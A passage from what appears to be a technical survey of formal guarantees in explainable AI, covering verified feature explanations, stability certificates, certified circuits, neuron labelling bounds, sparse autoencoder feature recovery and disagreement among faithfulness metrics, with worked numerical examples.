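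FAME's sets are minimal only relative to its approximate verifier, since an exact one might release more features. They can still be smaller than sets found with an exact verifier. For one convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, FAME kept an average of 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, kept 338 and took 185 seconds. The paper claims consistently smaller explanations, but for a fully connected network on the same task, FAME kept 333 pixels and VeriX+ kept 313.

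### Inputs that never occur

A proof over all possible inputs has to cover combinations of values that no real input has. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) object in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this makes explanations unnecessarily long. In their example, a model predicts that a married salesman with a high-school education earns at least $50,000. The only minimal sufficient set contains his education, occupation, marital status and relationship ("husband"). Marital status is needed because the proof also covers inputs that list someone as a husband but unmarried.

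One reply to the objection is to add background knowledge. The method searches the training data for rules that hold without exception, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and the proof then excludes inputs that break them. With this rule, marital status drops out of the explanation. The method also reports which rules each explanation relies on, so a person can reject an explanation based on a bad rule.

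This is a good answer for tables whose columns people understand, but the proof then guarantees that the output will stay the same only for inputs that obey the rules. A rule without exceptions in the training data may fail for the next applicant. For images, rules that separate possible pictures from impossible ones are much harder to write. A limit such as ε keeps the inputs close to a real picture but excludes many realistic changes.

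With background knowledge, an explanation can also include features that the model never uses. In the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Without background knowledge, the only minimal sufficient set for (1, 1) is {x₁}. If the proof can assume that the two features are equal, fixing x₂ also fixes x₁, so {x₂} is a minimal sufficient set too. The choice between proofs with and without background knowledge therefore resembles the choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values.

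### Stability certificates

Another way to make a guarantee feasible to compute is to consider only masked versions of the input. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, start with an attribution method such as SHAP and select its highest-scoring patches. They call the selection stable if the model's prediction stays the same no matter which other patches are added. With 49 of 196 patches selected, there are 2¹⁴⁷ combinations to check, so they certify stability only for up to r added patches.

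Their certificate requires a change to the model. The smoothed model averages the original model's outputs over many copies of the image, each of which keeps any given patch with probability λ. An added patch affects only the copies that keep it, so it can't change the probability of any class by more than λ. If the leading class is ahead of the next by a gap g, the prediction is safe for up to

r = g / (2λ)

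added patches.

Because g can't exceed 1, a smoothed model with λ = 1/4 never gets a certificate for more than two patches. Certifying ten patches would require a λ of at most 0.05, so each copy would show only about 5% of the image. The certificates apply only to the smoothed model. Xue and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy in their tests, but Jin and colleagues consider the trade-off severe and the certificates too conservative.

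Jin and colleagues' own sampling method, described earlier, runs the original model and estimates how often the prediction stays the same. They offer a second certificate for cases where it stays the same in every sample. If more than a fraction ε of all additions changed the prediction, the probability of seeing no change in N samples would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.1 and 90% confidence, this certificate needs 22 samples, while the estimate needs 150.

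They describe this as certifying "hard" stability, meaning that no addition changes the prediction, but the theorem allows up to 10% of additions to change it. With 49 patches selected, there are about 530,000 ways to add up to three more, so up to about 53,000 of them could still change the prediction. Checking them all at 1,000 images per second would take about nine minutes and prove whether any of them does. For up to ten added patches, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so sampling is the practical choice.

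### Merlin–Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) builds the explanation into the classifier and gives guarantees about how much the selected features reveal about an image's true class. The system has three programs. Merlin receives the whole image and sends a small part of it to Arthur, who names the class from that part alone or answers "Don't know". Morgana also sends Arthur parts of images, but tries to make him name the wrong class. Arthur can't tell which of them sent a part.

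Morgana's role is to prevent Merlin and Arthur from using a secret code. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither feature distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana can exploit this code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur would then classify as an island.

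Let ε now be the share of images on which Arthur fails, either because Merlin doesn't convince him of the right class or because Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. The main theorem assumes that Arthur plays as well as possible against the best possible Morgana. It guarantees that within some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data, every feature Merlin sends determines the class.

One of their examples shows why the restriction to a subset matters. The first class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and one group picture of six fruits. The second class has six pictures, one of each fruit, and one group picture of the six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever he can. Only the two group pictures cause failures, so ε is 2/14, or 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so its presence doesn't help identify the class over the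 whole dataset. It becomes informative only after one removes the group pictures.

A trained Morgana may also miss ways to fool Arthur that the best possible one would find, in which case the measured failure rate is lower than the one the theorem uses. A second theorem allows imperfect players but needs an assumption about how strong Morgana is relative to Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues tested the approach on two small datasets. The approach requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain the outputs of an existing one.

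## Circuits, neuron labels and learned features: guarantees inside the network

The methods discussed so far explain a model's output by its input features or its training data. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computation inside the network, using circuits, neuron labels and learned features. A circuit is a part of the network, such as a few neurons and their connections, that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. A neuron label is a short description, such as "lung opacity", of what makes a neuron active. A learned feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that may stand for a single concept. Researchers usually find these directions with a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

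### Circuits with certified faithfulness

Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing everything outside it at chosen values, often zeros or averages, and comparing the output with that of the full network. They call this patching. As with masking, the result depends on the values chosen. Most methods also check only a sample of inputs, so a circuit could match the network on every sampled input and fail on a slightly different image.

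Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a neural network verifier, the same kind of tool that certifies sufficient sets of input features. They define three kinds of guarantee:

- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image.
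- Patching robustness means that the circuit stays within the tolerance whatever values the rest of the network takes, as long as some input in a given region could produce those values.
- Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary components, in one of four senses.

To certify input robustness, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the two parts receive separate inputs, and the full network's activations fill in the components that the circuit leaves out.

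### From a faithful circuit to a minimal one

Hadad and colleagues illustrate minimality with a toy network that has two binary inputs and six nodes. XOR, written ⊕, is 1 if exactly one of the two values it combines is 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes.

| Node | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if the XOR of its nodes is also always x₂.

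| Grade of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} shows why testing single removals isn't enough. Removing v₂ alone leaves nothing to cancel v₃, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own.

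Greedy deletion works on circuits as it does on input features, except that it drops a component only if the circuit stays faithful without it. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed produces a locally minimal circuit. Guaranteeing a subset-minimal circuit requires faithfulness to be monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single pass is then enough, as it was for sufficient sets. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the toy network, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not.

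Hadad and colleagues prove that the robustness guarantees can ensure the missing monotonicity. This requires the circuit to be robust to both inputs and patching, and the patching region to include the input region. The network must also be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region.

This last condition is hard to meet because components that share inputs tend to change together. It fails in the toy network, where v₂ and v₃ are always equal. If we let every node take its possible values independently, including combinations that never occur, a change in any of the first five nodes flips the output, and the only minimal circuit is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. Greedy deletion then always finds this circuit, but it is nearly the whole network and includes four nodes that cancel out on every real input. Other networks can have several minimal circuits even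 with monotonicity, so the result can again depend on the order of deletion.

To find the smallest faithful circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If faithfulness is monotonic, a smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. In their experiments, they searched only for blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. Some circuits from greedy deletion matched this bound, so they were as small as possible.

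### Results on four vision models

The experiments compared greedy deletion using sampled inputs with greedy deletion using a verifier. The models classified small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB), or processed runway images (TaxiNet). The MNIST circuits consisted of neurons, and the others consisted of convolutional filters. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset.

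| Dataset | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Size with sampling | Size with certification | Time with certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits were robust because the procedure removes a component only if the verifier confirms that the circuit stays robust without it. The frequent failures of sampling are more informative, as is the fact that certification added at most about three components on average. However, sampling took less than half a second per circuit. The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits that relied on zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance over the whole patching region, and the certified circuits were about the same size.

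Hadad and colleagues also write that even infinitesimal changes to the input break sampled circuits. Their experiments don't support such a general claim, because they tested regions of a fixed size and nearly half of the sampled CIFAR-10 circuits survived.

The most demanding model was a ResNet for CIFAR-10, whose images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so this kind of guarantee is not yet possible for large language models.

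### Neuron labels as learning in reverse

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive bounds for neuron labels from an analogy with supervised learning. A developer who trains a classifier starts with a concept, such as "cat", and searches many possible networks for one that matches it. A researcher who labels a neuron does the reverse, searching a list of concepts for the one that best matches the neuron. Both choose the candidate with the best score on a sample, so bounds from learning theory apply in both cases.

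The main theorem assumes a finite list of concepts and independently drawn images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured similarity between the neuron and every concept on the list is then within some margin r of its true value. The label with the highest measured similarity is therefore at most 2r worse than the best label on the list. If similarity is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present, Hoeffding's inequality gives

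r = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

for K concepts and n images. With 1,000 concepts, about 2,000 images are enough for r = 0.05 with 90% confidence. A single concept would need 600, as in the masking experiment. Long lists are cheap because K appears only inside a logarithm.

But accuracy can be a poor measure of similarity. If a neuron is active on 5% of images, a concept that never occurs matches it on 95% of images. Yan and colleagues simulate such a neuron with the two concepts below. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images where the concept is present and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

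| Concept | Share of images with the concept | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5% | 0.960 | 0.43 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 0.951 | 0.02 |

IoU clearly separates the two concepts, while accuracy barely does. But the bound for IoU counts only images that contain the concept or activate the neuron, so for this neuron, the same margin with 1,000 concepts can take about 40,000 images instead of 2,000. Accuracy converged fastest in the simulations, but the two concepts' accuracies differ by less than a margin of 0.05.

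### When the right label is missing

The theorem compares the chosen label only with the other labels on the list. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that people take to represent lung opacity, although it responds to a hospital's markings on the image. Suppose the list includes "lung opacity" but not "hospital markings", and the hospital that marks its images also treats the sickest patients. "Lung opacity" could have the highest similarity, and using more images would only make that result more certain. A low score for the best label would suggest that the right label may be missing, but a wrong label that is correlated with the right one can still score well.

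Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the images 100 times, label the neuron each time, and return a set of labels that together won at least 95 of the runs. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, all 100 runs can produce the same wrong label.

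The largest model in these experiments was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The labelling method NetDissect gave the model's neurons stable, concrete labels, while another method, CLIP-Dissect, gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Each label may be close to the best one by its own method's similarity measure, so the theorem doesn't resolve the disagreement.

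### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is designed to find these directions. It converts an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, then reconstructs h as a sum of learned directions weighted by the numbers in z. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping z sparse, either through a penalty (the L1 design) or by zeroing all but the k largest numbers (the TopK design).

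A low loss shows that the directions reconstruct the activations well. Proving that they are also the network's own features requires assumptions about how the network produces its activations. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few true features with positive weights. Before a language model predicts the word "burglary", for example, the vector might combine "muddy footprint" and "broken window".

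They first prove identifiability, meaning here that only one set of directions fits the data, except that a feature may split into several finer ones. The proof requires each vector to contain only a few features and the features to be nearly perpendicular. Features must also rarely occur together. With n features, each one must be present in well below 1/√n (1% for 10,000 features) of any other feature's occurrences. Related concepts in real text, such as "Paris" and "France", probably occur together far more often than that.

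A second theorem shows that, after a fixed number of steps, a certain training procedure gives every true feature at least one autoencoder unit whose weights point in almost exactly the same direction. The theorem further assumes, among other things, that feature directions are drawn randomly, that all features occur with similar frequency, and that units don't affect one another during training. If every vector contains three equally strong features, the number of units must also grow at least as fast as about n^2.5, which is about a million units for 256 features. In simulations where the units did interact, 2,048 units could recover the features, but the recovery rate dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

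Chen and colleagues then ran a more elaborate version of their algorithm on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The theorem doesn't cover this version, and nobody knows the model's true features, so they checked consistency between random seeds. Their method was more consistent than TopK but less consistent than L1 in three of four comparisons. These comparisons included only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of the autoencoder's 66,000 units (about 200 or 33 units).

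### A perfect reconstruction of the wrong features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that even the autoencoder with the lowest possible loss can misreport the features. In one of their examples, an activation vector has two dimensions but encodes three features:

| Feature | Direction | True strength | Strength according to the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
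| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0.8 | 0 |

Features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder has the correct directions, but it misses feature 3 and makes feature 1 look the strongest. Further training on this vector would not help because the reconstruction error is already zero.

No other method could recover the true strengths from this vector alone, because both columns of strengths produce the same vector. Later layers that receive only this vector also compute the same output for both columns, so it is debatable whether the network still represents feature 3 at this point.

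Cui and colleagues also prove that the lowest-loss solution is unique and recovers every feature if features are so sparse that two are almost never active together and the autoencoder has as many units as there are features. This theorem describes the best possible solution, but training may stop at a worse one. It is compatible with the theorems of Chen and colleagues, who allow several features to be active at once but exclude opposite directions.

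The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an autoencoder still returns a reconstruction when such assumptions fail. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can change the random seed to test whether training always leads to the same answer. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement, mostly with larger TopK autoencoders.

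The autoencoders were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Features from two autoencoders were then paired, and a pair counted as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

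Many of the unshared features still had sensible descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A user can't tell from such a description whether another run would have found the same feature.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which is not convex and has many local minima. Longer training increased the overlap. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 to test whether enough training would remove the disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. With up to 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's,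 because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

The unstable features lay in a lower-dimensional part of activation space that was similar in every run, although the individual directions within it changed, just as two maps can describe the same terrain while one uses north and east as its axes and the other uses northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Their autoencoders almost always recovered 80 features with unrestricted directions. Another 20 features all lay in one plane, and the features the autoencoders learned for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theorems of Chen and colleagues exclude this case because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions.

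This instability may not matter much for many purposes, since removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions. It matters more to someone who wants a complete list of the concepts a model uses, because each run will produce a different list.

Stability across seeds doesn't prove that a feature is correct either. L1 autoencoders had almost no unstable features, but they captured only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders at similar sparsity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers usually count a feature as recovered if its direction is similar enough to a reference direction, and don't routinely test whether changing the feature affects the network.

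### Several circuits for one behaviour

The six-node network shows that circuits can have the same problem. Sixteen of its 64 possible circuits always output x₂. Five of these are subset-minimal, but they don't all compute x₂ the same way. The circuit {v₁} copies x₂, while each of the other four combines one of v₂ and v₃ with one of v₄ and v₅ to compute x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂).

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of non-identifiability in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit in it and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. When they tried to interpret the neurons as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

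One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, two neurons might compute A = 2x₁ + x₂ and B = x₁ + 2x₂, while the rest of the network depends only on A + B and outputs 1 when this sum is 3.

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A + B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

To read a neuron as a logic gate, we choose a threshold above which it counts as "on". With a threshold of 0.5, A is on if either input is 1, so it computes OR. With a threshold of 2.5 it computes AND, and with 1.5 it copies x₁. The same thresholds make B compute OR, compute AND and copy x₂, respectively. The output is then "A but not B" if A is OR and B is AND, "B but not A" if A is AND and B is OR, and "exactly one of A and B" if they copy the inputs. All three accounts predict the output correctly.

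Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. A match counted as perfect if every intervention on those neurons changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms, so even this causal test didn't single out one explanation.

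The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because adding a useless node to a working circuit produces another working circuit. This partly explains why the six-node network has 16 faithful circuits but only five subset-minimal ones. Still, minimality doesn't single out one circuit, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simple or sparse explanations didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

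Their largest network had 784 inputs and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each becomes a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with all the earlier layers. They acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

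### Can several explanations be valid?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be good. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and suggest that researchers could judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the model. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

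This is a good reply if every valid explanation gives the same answer to the user's question. Suppose that in the six-node network, x₁ encodes an applicant's race and x₂ whether her income is high. Someone who only wants to predict the output can use any of the five minimal circuits. But an auditor asking whether the network processes race would conclude from {v₁} that it doesn't, and from {v₂, v₄} that it does.

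The network processes race, but the effects currently cancel out. If further training changed v₃, the effects might no longer cancel, and the network could begin to treat applicants differently by race. The auditor therefore also needs to know about the other circuits. With a guarantee of the strongest grade of minimality, she would get only {v₁}, the one minimal circuit that leaves race out.

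## How faithfulness and usefulness are tested

Researchers run experiments to test whether an explanation matches the model and whether it helps anyone. An explanation may fail such a test because the algorithm drew too few samples, or because the limit it converges to is itself unfaithful or unhelpful. A convergence theorem can help distinguish the two causes.

### Deleting, keeping and restoring features

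The most common tests of faithfulness hide parts of the input and record how the model's output changes. A deletion test masks features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and the output should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful. An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the features in the same order, so a faithful ranking should make the output rise quickly. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies both tests to LIME and summarises each by the area under the curve of the model's output as features are masked or restored. A small area is good for deletion and a large one for insertion. The paper notes that neither test assesses whether the highlighted regions mean anything to a human reader.

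Other tests evaluate a selected set of features. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the selected features are deleted, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only those features are kept, and a small fall is good. Sufficiency in this sense is a much weaker requirement than in the verification methods, because it checks one way of filling in the other features instead of all of them.

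The same explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose Watson and Floridi's bank, which approves anyone who is white or wealthy, approves a wealthy white applicant, and an explanation of the approval selects only wealth. Keeping wealth and deleting race preserves the approval, so the explanation gets the best possible score for sufficiency. Deleting wealth also preserves the approval, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. If the bank approved only people who were both white and wealthy, the scores would be reversed.

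Both tests also depend on how one hides a feature, as Picard and colleagues found. And the tests resemble some of the methods they evaluate. Shapley values average the effects of hiding features, so a test that hides features in the same way gives them an advantage over methods that measure something else.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A second family of tests treats the attributions as predictions of how the output will change when the input changes. Infidelity, a measure from 2019, is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the output under random changes to the input, so lower is better. The predicted change is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution.

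The result depends on which changes to the input the test includes. The model f = x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). Setting x₁, x₂, or both to zero lowers the output by 6. The table gives the mean squared error of three explanations that each assign the same number to both features.

| Attributions | One feature deleted | Both deleted | All three changes, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
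| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 36 | 12 |

Each explanation scores best in one column. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign 3 to each feature, which is perfect on one version of the test and the worst of the three on another. No pair of attributions predicts all three changes correctly, because the features interact and a sum of separate attributions can't represent that interaction.

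Another metric, faithfulness correlation, measures only whether the attributions and the changes in output rise and fall together. Doubling every attribution would leave this score unchanged but could make the infidelity much worse.

Tests that change the input at random have their own sampling error. A finite-sample bound can establish how many changes are enough to measure a score reliably, but not which column of the table to use.

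### How the criteria disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model for which a different explanation scores best on each of three criteria. The model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Deleting one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

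| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation correctly gives the effect of deleting each feature alone, which is what infidelity measures here. But features 1 and 2 do almost nothing without the others, so keeping only those two lowers the score from 20 to 1. The numbers in the table are exact, so sampling error does not cause the disagreement.

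Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs the test compares with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how the test combines the results. For example, comprehensiveness and a standard deletion score count the same response in the explanation's favour and differ only in which altered inputs they compare with the original.

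Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why criteria might disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share an idea that leaves some choices open and make those choices differently, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. More samples could reduce only the third kind of disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reason. All eight criteria use the model's outputs to judge an explanation, but an attribution doesn't specify how to read it. One reader may take it as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, another as a selection of the features that matter.

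This is convincing for the eight criteria, though the shared standard partly results from the paper's choice of criteria. The paper's common form covers only tests that use the outputs of a fixed model, so it excludes tests that retrain the model without a feature and tests that examine the model's internal computation, where rival ideas of faithfulness are most likely to appear.

### Choosing a criterion for a rejected loan

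If the general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open, they have to be made according to how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which have to state the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history.

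The setting gives fairly clear guidance on the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their procedure with a profile at a favourable level, the 75th percentile, of every predictor. The procedure also allows a profile close to the approval threshold. Shanklin and colleagues prefer this option because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. One of the example methods in the official interpretation of the rules also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

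The setting is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score (in log-odds), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
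| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for her credit use, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column isn't a general solution. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, improving only one would achieve nothing, so both would get zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices counts against the Shapley ranking here but doesn't supply a rule to replace it. A lender might want such a rule, but the conclusion still shows what the lender has to justify.

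With a larger set of factors, a convergence theorem could ensure that two applicants with identical records receive the same reasons, which matters for fair treatment. The theorem would not establish that late payments and inquiries are the right reasons to send.

### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid some of these choices by building a case where they already know the right answer. They can write the model by hand, as Garreau and his co-authors did when they tested LIME on linear models and small decision trees. They can also train a model on data to which they have added a known signal, such as brain scans with artificial lesions.

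When a test uses data generated from a known formula, a mismatch between the explanation and the formula may come from the model rather than the explanation. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generates 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula and trains several accurate models on them. Under the formula, credit utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies, with mean absolute Shapley values of 25 and 24. For a convolutional network, the values are 22.6 and 25.4, which reverses the order. If the network learned a slightly different formula, its Shapley values may describe the network correctly even though they are wrong about the data. Attributing the mismatch to the explanation would first require showing that the network had learned the original formula.

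Researchers can also use planted answers to test whether more samples improve an explanation. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) used images with only 2⁶, or 64, possible maskings. LIME's results moved closer to the planted answer as the number of samples grew, and using all 64 removed the randomness. But the paper also treats LIME's final result as evidence that the planted answer is correct, so the agreement between the two can't validate both.

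*Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* (2020) found that LIME's explanations did not steadily improve with more samples on a small loan dataset. On one measure of correctness, LIME averaged 0.35 with 5 samples, 0.32 with 25 and 0.35 with 50. The paper treats the result at 5 samples as an artefact of how it measures distance from the planted values, and still predicts better explanations with more samples.

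Two other studies varied the number of samples but had no known correct explanation to compare against. *c-Eval* (2019) scores an explanation by holding its selected features fixed and measuring how much the rest of the image must change to alter the prediction. LIME's scores rose between 100 and 4,000 samples, with little further gain at 10,000. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) trained an autoencoder on LIME explanations of images with 50 superpixels and measured how well it learned their distribution. The score rose from 0.031 with 10 samples to 0.498 with 100 and 0.536 with 500. This score measures how regular the explanations are across images, which is closer to stability than to faithfulness.

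Except on the loan data, the pattern fits the expectation that early samples remove noise and later ones approach a fixed limit. Once a score levels off, any remaining fault probably comes from the method, its settings or the test. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* offers a practical way to check this. Its method uses a first batch of samples to predict how many more will narrow the uncertainty about a feature's importance to a chosen width, much as Covert and Lee's stopping rule does for KernelSHAP. None of the four studies of sample size measured whether people performed better when explanations were computed from more samples.

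### A feature that matters only to the model

An explanation can pass a deletion test and still mislead people about the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, illustrate this with suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions although they carry no information about the outcome by themselves. The version below reverses the sign of the noise in their simplest example. A model has to predict y from two features:

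x₁ = y + noise and x₂ = noise.

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. If y and the noise are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases:

| y | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

x₂ alone doesn't help predict y, because x₂ is 1 equally often for both values of y. But x₁ is 0 in both of the middle rows, and only x₂ distinguishes them.

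Explanation algorithms give x₂ credit. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂ everywhere. In the first row, the marginal Shapley values are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The conditional values are 1 and 0 in that row, but 1/2 and 1/2 in the second. A deletion test also shows that x₂ matters. Replacing x₂ with its average of 0 changes the outputs to 2, 0, 0 and −2 and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1.

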